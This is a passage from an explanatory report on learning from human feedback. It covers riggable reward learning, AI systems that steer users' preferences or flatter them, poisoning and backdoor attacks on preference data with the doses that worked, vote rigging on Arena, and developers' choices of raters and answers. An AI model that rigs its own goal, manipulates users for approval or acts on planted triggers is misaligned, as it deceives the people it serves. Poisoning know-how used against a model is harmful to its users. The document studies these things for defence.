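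Suppose first that the parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what. Asking either of them reveals a fact that the child can't alter. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable. Formally, let μ be a possible state of the world, h everything the learner does and observes, and R a goal. Learning is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The world fixes the goal through P(R | μ), and the learner's experience only provides evidence about which world it is in.

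Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is then 50% whichever parent the child asks. This learning is unriggable, which means that no way of acting changes the goal the learner can expect on average. In symbols, the sum Σ_h P(h | π) · E[R | h] must be the same for every policy π, from any point onwards. The child can still influence the result, because the parents disagree half the time, and then the career depends on which parent the child asks.

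If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the learning is riggable, because the child can get the easier goal by asking the mother. The child does better by asking her even if it loses a point for doing so whichever career is right, since 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

A riggable learner may also avoid learning. In a simulation, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, and the learner had this information. But until it asked one of them, it treated the doctor and banker goals as equally likely, so it went straight for the banker's money, with an expected score of 4.9. It scored −0.1 on the doctor goal, which both parents would have given it, when it could have scored 0.9.

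An unriggable learning process can still give an AI system a reason to manipulate its own goal. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays White or Black according to a coin toss and has the goal of winning for that side. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that its goal will be for its opponent to win. The goal is still equally likely to be a White win or a Black win, so the process is unriggable. But the program does better by swapping, since losing on purpose is easier than winning.

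Their remedy is to make the goal depend on something the system can't affect. A system told to maximise "whatever goal is in this envelope in an hour" can write its own goal, but it gains nothing by doing so if it is told to maximise the goal that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched it on. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to learn what its users would have approved of if they had never talked to it. Nobody can observe that directly, and people who don't use the chatbot are an imperfect guide to it.

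Preventing rigging also conflicts with keeping systems correctable. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. The designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle in advance what counts as evidence of the goal, down to what "asking" and "parent" mean.

Their learner plans ahead and has an accurate model of how its actions will affect its goal. Most chatbot training rewards a single answer or a short conversation, so it gives a model less incentive to reshape its users over months, but the booking assistant needed only two turns.

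### Which version of a changed person counts?

A ban on influencing what people want is unattractive because some influence is welcome, such as that of a good tutor or therapist. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whose judgement should count when a person changes. In one example, Alice tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does, so it helps her keep eating badly. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

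In another example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later exposure at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is positive from the third exposure onwards. Using only a person's original judgement would protect Bob, but it would fail Derek, who longs to be a poet and would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served Derek's original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

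Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question and find a flaw in each:

| Whose judgement counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end, looking back | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the later person miserable |
| The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop better than that |
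| The person at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | Often allows the AI to do nothing |
| The person now, considering only the next step | Still allows quick manipulation and limits what the AI can do |
| One version chosen as correct, such as the person after ideal reflection | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version the person could become, all of whom must prefer the result to having no AI | Often allows the AI to do nothing |

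Standard training on preference data comes closest to the second row, because raters judge an answer after it has influenced them. An answer that wins them over by flattery or by hiding information therefore counts as good.

The analysis also casts doubt on OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction. Looking further ahead helps when people come to regret something, such as clickbait, which attracts clicks today but reduces trust later. This was one reason YouTube explored optimising over longer periods. But it makes matters worse when people come to like what changed them. Converting Bob brings the system no gain over one or two steps but a large gain over a year. Weighting long-term satisfaction would have discouraged GPT-4o's flattery only if users eventually tired of it.

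Ratings alone can't show which changes in a user's preferences are legitimate. If the AI had shown Bob exercise videos that he hated at first and later loved, his ratings could have been the same, and most people would call that help. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula will identify the legitimate changes, but they point out that people manage without one when they help friends whose wishes change. A developer still has to judge whether each kind of influence is legitimate, using something other than the approval it produced.

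### When users push back or leave

Users can try to steer a system by choosing what to respond to. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide rationally whether to start something but impulsively how long to continue. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose the listener plays ten tracks after starting on the singer and four after starting on calm music. A service that maximises listening will keep offering the singer unless the listener declines more than 60% of the time, which brings the average below four tracks per offer.

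With each refusal, users give up some enjoyment now in exchange for better suggestions later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the system steers everyone else towards its own objective. Adding a small burden, such as an extra click whose only benefit is to register disapproval, greatly reduces how far ahead users must look. The model assumes that the system interprets people's behaviour perfectly, so its results are more useful for understanding incentives than for judging any particular product.

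Some users leave, which changes whose feedback the system learns from even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose 55 of a chatbot's 100 users prefer candid answers and 45 prefer flattery. After an update makes the chatbot more flattering, 20 of the 55 stop using it. The remaining users prefer flattery by 45 to 35, so the next round of feedback appears to support the update.

Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, study this process in a market with several systems. Each user has a favourite, perhaps out of habit or brand loyalty, and picks it with probability τ. Otherwise, the user picks whichever system currently makes the smallest error for them. Each system learns only from the users who pick it, and is updated to reduce its error for them.

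Suppose an assistant could serve both programmers and nurses well, but mostly programmers choose it. It then gets little data that would correct its mistakes about nursing. Nurses who compare assistants choose a different one, so it never gets the data it needs to improve. Narang and colleagues call this the overspecialisation trap. They prove that when τ is at least one half, there are markets in which a system settles on a model with an arbitrarily large average error across the whole population, even though there is a single model with a small error for everyone. They prove this by constructing such a market, which doesn't show how common these markets are.

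In one market simulated with real data, five systems predicted which people in Alabama had jobs, and each group of similar people had its own favourite system. One system ended up about 60% accurate across the population, 18 percentage points below a model trained on everyone. Its own users would have given little sign of this, because the system had adapted to them.

The proposed solution is for a system to send its competitors questions typical of the whole population, then train on their answers along with its own users' data. In the employment example, this raised the weak system's accuracy to about 78%, and as few as 50 to 100 answers from competitors gave most of the improvement. The method works if most competitors are good, if one is known to be good, or if the system knows which competitor each kind of person prefers and can consult that one.

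Borrowing worked here because some competitor had learned from the true answers for each group. With values, a competitor's reply is only a guess at what its users want, and a competitor trained for approval will pass on its sycophancy to systems that borrow from it. The model also assumes that everyone picks some system. If nurses avoided chatbots altogether, no competitor would have learned from them either.

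## How much can a few hostile users or raters change?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how a model behaves. In a system that learns from feedback, the attacker may be a user who votes dishonestly, a rater who marks the worse answer as better, or someone who can edit the dataset. How much damage each can do depends largely on what they control.

### Tay

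Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted that it had failed to prepare for this kind of abuse.

There is little evidence that the chatbot Tay learned bigotry from its users, though people often cite it as an example of this. Some of its worst posts came from users asking it to repeat text, which requires no learning. Tay also wrote offensive replies without being asked to repeat anything. Microsoft said that it had built Tay from public data and from material by its staff, including improvisational comedians, but it never published whether or how conversations changed the system. The episode does show that hostile users can make a chatbot misbehave in public within hours.

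### Prompts and votes

Chatbot users write prompts and vote on the answers, but they don't write the answers that a developer trains on, so they seem able to encourage only things the model already says. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prompts and votes are enough to teach a model something false. It simulated a user who gets the model to produce a false answer some of the time and approves only that answer. Training makes the false answer more likely, and it might then appear when somebody else asks an ordinary question.

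The main tests used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The simulated attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 rated answers in the training data, and the rest came from the UltraFeedback dataset. The researchers then asked the model open questions and questions with two options, one true and one false.

| What the attacker promoted | False or insecure option chosen | Open answers |
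|---|---|---|
| Claims about invented things | 5% before, 51% to 65% after | No effect |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | No effect |
| Insecure computer code | 53% after | 60% insecure after |

The two-option questions make the attack look stronger than it is. A model that guessed would pick the false option half the time, so a rise from 5% to 51% shows only that the model stopped rejecting the invented claim. When the researchers asked an open question about the same subject, the model still gave its original answer, even when up to 40% of the votes were hostile. In a larger test with 5,000 hostile votes out of 10,000, 16% of open answers contained the false claim.

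Code was easier to corrupt. After 200 hostile votes, 60% of the model's programs skipped the check that a website's security certificate is genuine. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it has learned. The model's general ability barely changed in any of the tests, so a developer who looked only at a standard benchmark would have missed the attack.

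The effect also depended on the training method. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), the same dose led the model to choose false claims about invented things in 11% of two-option questions and to state them in 5% of open answers. The effect on two-option questions was several times smaller than with the first method, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable.

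An attacker may be able to cast a tenth of the votes without making up a tenth of the users. If ordinary users rate 1% of the answers they receive and an attacker rates every one, the attacker casts 10% of the votes by receiving about one in 900 of all answers. That is 111 answers for a specialised assistant that gives 100,000 between updates, and over a million for a chatbot that gives a billion.

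### Planting a backdoor

Like users, some paid raters both write prompts and judge the answers. This lets them plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual word. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated raters who attached a trigger to harmful requests and marked the more harmful answer as better. The experiments used the harmlessness part of the HH-RLHF dataset, about 42,500 comparisons, and Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

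Poisoning just 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212, was enough to cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, its accuracy stayed normal.

The chatbot trained with that reward model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor survived only when about 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,000, were hostile. An attack confined to one harmful topic needed 3%. Hostile raters don't directly influence the reinforcement learning stage, where the reward model scores the chatbot's responses. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the raters' prompts for reinforcement learning, both of which help the attacker.

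*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reported that attacking DPO took 4% to 5% poisoned data when the comparisons to poison were picked at random, and that attacking reinforcement learning took at least 4%. It also reported that 0.5% was enough for DPO, but only for an attacker who can train a copy of the model on the clean data and use it to pick the most influential comparisons. Comparing that 0.5% with the 4% for reinforcement learning is misleading, because the attackers differ as well as the training methods.

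Llama-2 7B scored 3.4 on a five-point harmfulness scale, as judged by GPT-4, when 0.5% of its training data was carefully chosen poison, and 2.3 when the same share was randomly chosen poison. The best choices for Llama-2 hardly overlapped with those for two other models, so an outsider couldn't easily find them by experimenting on a different model. In the same study, a lower β, meaning a weaker penalty for changing the model during training, made models easier to poison.

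### Reversing labels

Many raters judge prompts and answers that other people or models have written, so a hostile rater can only lie about which answer is better. Without a trigger, this is a weak way to make a model harmful. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B, reversing 25% of the labels, chosen for maximum effect, had about the same effect as reversing 50% at random. Even the chosen reversals had less effect than a backdoor planted in randomly selected examples.

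An attacker can need fewer reversed labels when the change they want doesn't directly oppose what honest raters are judging. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) reversed 5% of labels to make answers longer, using an existing method to choose which ones. They trained Phi-3.5-mini and two Llama-2 models with DPO. On a safety dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, answers were 25% to 44% longer than those of models trained on the original labels. On HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000 comparisons, they were 55% to 163% longer. Five percent of HH-RLHF is about 8,000 labels, far more than one rater would usually supply.

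Kusaka and colleagues then looked for an attack that needed fewer reversals. A reward model may use a few thousand features of an answer to fit over a hundred thousand comparisons, so many different sets of labels lead to the same scores. An attacker who can see the whole dataset can search for the set that requires the fewest reversals. This reduced the number of reversals by 8% to 13% on the smaller dataset and by 20% to 30% on HH-RLHF. On HH-RLHF the effect also weakened, with Phi-3.5-mini's answers becoming 27% longer instead of 55%. The method did not reduce the number of reversals on a dataset of only 3,820 comparisons.

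There is also a minimum number of reversals that any attack needs. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derive it for DPO with a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Training follows the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the data's pull on the model. In this simplified model, reversing one label changes the gradient by a fixed amount of at most 2β, whatever the model has already learned. If g is the pull of the honest data on a model that already behaves as the attacker wants, then

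number of reversals ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

where ‖g‖ is the size of that pull. With β at 0.1, overcoming a pull of 20 takes at least 100 reversals. The true minimum may be much higher, because the reversals must also push in the right direction, and sometimes no set of reversals works. In one test on 50 real comparisons, the researchers' algorithms found exactly the seven reversals that they had planted as a solution. Nobody has tested the formula on a full language model. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), the same researchers use the result for defence, by discarding the comparisons whose reversal could do the most damage.

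### Writing the training examples

Someone who can edit the dataset can also write the answers, so they don't depend on what the model produces. Hillel and colleagues tested this as an upper limit on their own attack. They put 200 poisoned examples directly into the set of 2,000 instead of obtaining them through prompts and votes. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of two-option questions and stated it in 93% of open answers. With the same amount of poisoned data, an ordinary user's votes hadn't changed open answers about facts.

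In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In 3% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, they added a trigger to the prompt and rewrote the preferred answer to mention one of four terms, such as Tesla or Trump. After training each model with DPO, they measured how much more often it used the term when the trigger was present. The average increase ranged from less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Without the trigger, most models used the terms about as often as before.

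Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 31 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 78 for the 14-billion one and 54 for the 32-billion one. Results also varied widely within a single model. Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump 86 points more often but Tesla only 6 points more often. When the researchers changed the trigger, the Tesla figure rose to 97. A model that resists one attack may therefore be vulnerable to a slightly different one.

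Measurements by Fu and colleagues suggest that very small doses of poisoned data have little effect on a model, although the researchers conclude that even a minimal amount can change it substantially. The logarithm of a term's frequency rose in roughly a straight line with the poisoned share of the data. By the line they fitted for Tesla in Llama-3-8B, a share of 3% multiplies the term's frequency by about 74, but a share of 0.1% multiplies it by only 1.15.

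In a second attack, the researchers added a trigger to 5% of the prompts in UltraFeedback and reversed the labels on one quality at a time, without changing the answers. With the trigger present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points depending on the model, while honesty scores fell by at most 12. Some backdoors also worked with triggers other than the original. For example, when the poisoned prompts gave the year as 2024 or 2025, the damage also appeared in prompts that gave it as 2026 or 2027.

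### The share of poison or the number of examples?

Most of these studies report the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the whole dataset. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned examples when the developer has ten times as much data. But collecting more data gives no protection if success depends on the number of poisoned examples.

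The best evidence on how many poisoned documents an attack needs comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that paired a trigger with gibberish to the training text. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

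Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The attackers in both experiments wrote whole examples, and neither experiment used preference data. However, Hillel and colleagues report a similar result for votes. With 100 hostile votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack.

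Other results suggest that an attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, made models generally favourable towards Catholicism and found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analysed an attacker who adds comparisons to force a model into one exact pattern of behaviour. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number of comparisons this attacker needs grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

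These findings are easier to reconcile if only honest data about the same thing counteracts poisoned data. Suppose ten people have compared two answers about the mayor of a small town, and six preferred the accurate one. Three added votes for the other answer change the count from 6–4 to 6–7. Those three votes cut the optimal policy's probability of giving the accurate answer from 98% to 18%, if β is 0.1 and the two answers start out equally likely.

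If 10,000 people had compared the answers and split 6,000 to 4,000, overturning the majority would take 2,001 added votes. Reversing existing votes would take about half as many, because each reversal takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Two reversals would overturn the small majority, and 1,001 would overturn the large one.

In both cases, the hostile votes must make up a sizeable share of the votes on that question. But a question with few votes stays just as easy to manipulate if the developer collects another million comparisons about cooking and algebra. The same applies to minor companies, little-known people, and languages that few raters speak. French is scarce in Arena's data, for example, so an attacker targeting French answers would have far fewer honest votes to outweigh than the size of the full dataset suggests.

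A trigger is the extreme case because honest data almost never contains it, and so doesn't counteract the poisoned examples. That would explain why 250 poisoned documents worked regardless of the amount of clean text around them. A fondness for Catholicism is easier to counteract, since many ordinary examples bear on a model's preferences.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Rando and Tramèr report a result that doesn't quite fit it. They used a trigger, yet concluded that the share of poisoned examples probably mattered more than the number. Their reason was that training twice on data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than training once on data with 5%, even though training twice showed the model more poisoned prompts in total. A more direct test would have held the number of poisoned examples fixed while changing the amount of clean data. Real models also generalise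 between related questions, so honest votes about other mayors may give the small town some protection.

### Rigging the votes on Arena

Hostile votes on a public leaderboard can mislead a developer that picks versions of its model by rank, even if the developer never trains on them. Arena hides the two models' names until after the vote, so anyone who wants to promote one model must first work out which answer it wrote.

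Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, identified the model behind an answer with more than 95% accuracy. In an offline simulation of Arena without bot protection, about a thousand votes were then enough to change the ranking. The researchers worked with Arena's developers on safeguards.

Someone who wants to rig votes for one model can wait for it to appear, but this is slow. When *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) was written, Arena had over 190 models, and any given one appeared in only about 1% of comparisons. But the site calculates all the models' scores together, so a vote between two other models can also move the target up or down. The paper used about 1.7 million past votes to show that rigging a few hundred new votes in this way could improve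 a model's rank.

A few hundred votes among 1.7 million is a far smaller share than most of the training attacks needed. This is partly because models close together in the ranking have nearly equal scores, so a tiny change can reverse their order. Lifting a poor model to the top takes many more votes. Both studies simulated the voting, so they show that rigging was possible, not that anyone had done it. Developers can also influence their models' rank without fake votes.

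### From experiments to real products

None of these training experiments attacked a chatbot in public use. The models were mostly small and old by current standards, but there is little sign that size alone protects a model. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between their 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, and the largest model that Fu and colleagues compared was far from the safest.

Hillel and colleagues also tried the first step of their attack on GPT-5. It produced the false answer 43% of the time, often enough to give an attacker many chances to vote for it. The researchers couldn't train GPT-5 on those votes, so the test doesn't show whether the false answers would have spread to ordinary questions.

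A large developer's practices probably matter more than the size of its model. At OpenAI, hostile votes would have to outweigh the other reward signals. A signal that checks facts might stop false financial news but might not stop insecure code, which can still pass a test of whether it does its job. Later training may also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw one fade slowly as they continued training on clean text, but did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full process that turns a model into a chatbot.

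Frequent updates like Cursor's also help an attacker, because each update learns from a smaller batch of feedback and a burst of hostile votes could make up more of it. Small groups of paid raters are vulnerable too, and two dishonest raters in a group of 40 are a more realistic threat than thousands of coordinated strangers. If the 40 or so contractors who worked on InstructGPT had all done equal amounts of work, two of them would have supplied 5% of the judgements, the share at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor survived.

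Attackers have tried to corrupt systems that learn from users. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on preventing abuse, wrote in 2018 that spammers regularly reported large amounts of spam as legitimate to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The method is the same as in the experiments with votes, though a spam filter makes a much simpler decision than a chatbot does.

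No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that hostile users or raters changed a deployed language model through its preference data. Tay is the closest well-known case, and nobody outside Microsoft can say whether it learned anything. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a successful backdoor stays hidden from anyone who doesn't know its trigger. Developers also rarely publish the feedback that outsiders would need to look for signs of an attack.

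## What do companies decide by choosing the raters, the prompts and the answers on offer?

A developer decides who votes, what they vote on, which answers they choose between and what standard they apply. These choices can change what a model learns even when every rater is honest and no votes are altered. An attacker, by contrast, has to outvote honest raters or find a question on which few of them have voted.

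### Recruitment and instructions

Companies first choose whom to hire. In September 2025, xAI laid off about 500 of the people who trained Grok, a third of its data annotation team, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). It cut generalists to focus on specialists. Specialists may be better at judging an answer about chemistry, but they are no better at deciding how a chatbot should talk about immigration.

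Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former xAI employees in early 2025. One worker thought xAI had designed its training process for raters, whom it calls "tutors", to filter out people with left-leaning beliefs. xAI didn't respond to a request for comment.

The evidence about instructions is stronger, because Business Insider saw the document that new tutors had to read. In it, xAI set out ten principles, such as "be unbiased", and graded sample answers. One sample question was whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok had said yes, then added that racism is often systemic and that the effects on marginalised groups may differ. xAI graded this answer as a violation, because the addition undermined what should have been "a hard yes".

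A tutor who prefers the longer answer but follows xAI's guidelines will mark it down. That choice looks the same in the preference data as a sincere one, so a reward model learns xAI's opinion as if it were the tutor's. In Coyne's terms, the tutor is extending the designers' judgement rather than giving evidence of what people prefer.

The same document also shows why developers need guidelines. xAI told tutors to flag answers that sexualised children, defamed someone or gave out Social Security numbers, and few people would want raters to judge such answers by personal taste. Not every grade favoured the right, either. xAI praised an answer that called the "one-drop rule" antiquated and a tool of discrimination. That rule classed anyone with any African ancestry as black.

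One tutor who had worked in the industry before called the job "very normal work". Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, told Business Insider that little is known about how OpenAI or Meta train their chatbots on divisive subjects. Still, he thought xAI was the biggest company actively trying to take a political stance.

### Prompts

Prompts determine which subjects a model gets feedback on. For a project on "political neutrality", xAI told workers to challenge Grok on feminism, socialism and gender identity, and to watch for terms such as LGBTQ+ that it used without being asked. For another project, workers reviewed hundreds of generated images involving Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, and picked at least two of the eight images shown for each prompt.

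The tutors said they had been told that the images came from requests by users of X, Musk's social network. The company still decides which users' requests to send to raters, even though taking prompts from users makes the choice look neutral. Prompts from users also leave out whatever is missing from the interaction sample, such as the physical and caring tasks that matter more to non-users.

### Answers that nobody offers

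Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, and 60 of 100 raters would like the reply to mention faith. The developer shows them two secular replies, and all 100 choose the warmer one. The data shows unanimous support for a secular reply. Each comparison uses only the difference between the scores of the two answers shown, so the score of a religious reply isn't part of the calculation. The reward model can still score a religious reply, but only by extrapolating from other comparisons. Reweighting the raters can't recover the majority's preference for faith, because all 100 made the same choice.

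The example is adapted from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta that tested how often this problem arises. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and each person judged 20 of them.

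Every prompt came with four answers. One was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers chose the other three by hand from answers the same model had written to reflect different values. Two of these stood at opposite ends of a scale, and the third was balanced.

Most prompts used one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and custom, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. Traditional and survival answers scored 0, balanced answers 0.5, and secular-rational and self-expression answers 1. A person's position on each scale was the average of these scores.

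In every country, people were spread widely around the middle. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely in English, and an AI judge placed the answers on the same scales. The answers from all the models fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side.

By the researchers' measure, the models' answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. The other 59% held values that were more traditional, or more concerned with survival, than those in any model's answers. This doesn't mean that people disliked 59% of the answers.

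The figure is rough because each person judged only about 14 prompts on these two scales, so some of the spread between people is chance. The main analysis also left out every case in which someone chose Llama's ordinary answer, which may understate how well that answer suited people. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

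The study's findings about the choice of answers matter more for training. Developers usually get answers to compare by running a model several times on the same prompt and letting chance vary the result. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers this way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival answer, averaged across the models. Choosing words more randomly didn't reliably produce a wider range of values.

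They then asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". The shares rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival answers, although the request named neither. If every prompt were equally likely to get a traditional answer, the 15% figure would imply a chance of about 4% per answer, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. Reaching 60% by drawing answers separately would then take 23 answers, more than a rater could sensibly compare.

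Another experiment tested whether raters who all wanted the same thing could overcome a narrow choice of answers. The researchers took prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge always prefer the answer closer to one chosen set of values, such as traditional values. Llama models trained on ordinary answers hardly moved towards those values, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When a single model supplied deliberately varied answers, the trained models beat their original versions in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

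The experiment shows that consistent feedback achieves little when the answers are too alike. But the same AI judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have noticed the difference in the results.

A company that offers varied answers must still decide how they should vary. Meta's team chose its scales after a smaller study in which about 200 people in each country could write the answer they wanted. The team acknowledges that it may still have missed values that matter to people.

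Instructing a model to express diverse values can also backfire, because the model may well insert a value where it doesn't belong. This may explain the apparent dislike of sustainability that Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment, a dataset of over 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people that Meta built using this method.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) examines a different distortion, caused by near-duplicate answers. Suppose 100 people compare every pair of three answers. Sixty prefer A to B, 60 prefer A to C, and 75 prefer B to C. That gives A 120 wins, B 115 and C 65. When people compare all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by total wins, so A comes first.

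Now the developer adds a fourth answer that is almost identical to C. A gains another 60 wins and B another 75, which puts B ahead 190 to 180. Nobody has changed their mind, and 60 of the 100 still prefer A to B. The paper calls a training method robust if adding an answer similar to an existing one barely changes the rewards the method learns.

### Which ratings count, and for how much

Developers discard many of the ratings they buy. Lambert says that teams expect to throw out a larger share of a vendor's early batches than of later ones because the quality is poor, and that millions of dollars' worth of data probably never reaches a final model.

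There is a good case for this, because some raters click carelessly, some may be attackers, and some vote honestly for dangerous answers, as sometimes happens on Arena. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues trained the raters, tested their attention and had people check the reasons the raters gave.

Some quality checks remove dissent along with error. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one style of answer, 20% consistently prefer another, and a developer drops anyone who agrees with other raters less than 40% of the time. Raters in the majority agree with a randomly chosen colleague about 80% of the time, and raters in the minority about 20%. Someone who clicks at random agrees half the time, so the rule removes the minority and keeps the random clicker. An attention test, in which one answer is plainly wrong, can catch careless raters without penalising unusual opinions.

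Companies can filter opinions from outside the rating process too, as OpenAI does when it reviews public input internally before revising its Model Spec.

The weights given to different signals can also change which answer wins. Suppose one answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while another scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 70% of the weight, the first answer wins by 0.68 to 0.62. With equal weights and the same judgements from the raters, the second wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

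The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that Musk championed a metric called "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to Grok. As part of the same push for popularity, xAI relaxed its limits on sexual material and ignored internal warnings, according to former employees and others. Even if the metric never became a training reward, managers who judge a chatbot by it have a reason to prefer whichever version people spend the most time talking to.

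### Choosing which version to publish

A company can also make many versions of a model, see which one people like best and release only that one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Companies could see the scores of their private versions and publish only the best.

Luck accounts for some of the advantage. A score based on a limited number of votes contains random error, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high. If the versions are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution, the higher of two scores will exceed the true value by 0.56 standard errors on average, and the highest of 27 by about 2. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

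LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these two scores lie within the expected margin of error. They do, but that doesn't answer the complaint that a company can publish whichever score happens to be higher.

Their better argument is that the advantage from luck shrinks as new votes arrive. They calculate that 50 private tests would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less after that. They also point out that the paper's much larger estimates come from a simulation in which the researchers chose how much the versions differed. The paper reports the simulation's result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

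New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, though the margins of error overlapped. LMArena considers it good that the site helps companies identify their best models, but these are the models that Arena's voters like best, and those voters tend to mark down refusals.

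Training on Arena data can tailor a model further. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the benchmark uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show a similar gain on Arena itself.

The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was fair. Singh and several co-authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. They believed that only some developers knew about private testing. LMArena said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

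The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allow developers to test several unreleased versions, receive the scores privately and withdraw a version. If a developer later releases one of these versions, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes correct for a lucky early score, but companies can select the version that best suits the voters' tastes.

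### Steering a finished model

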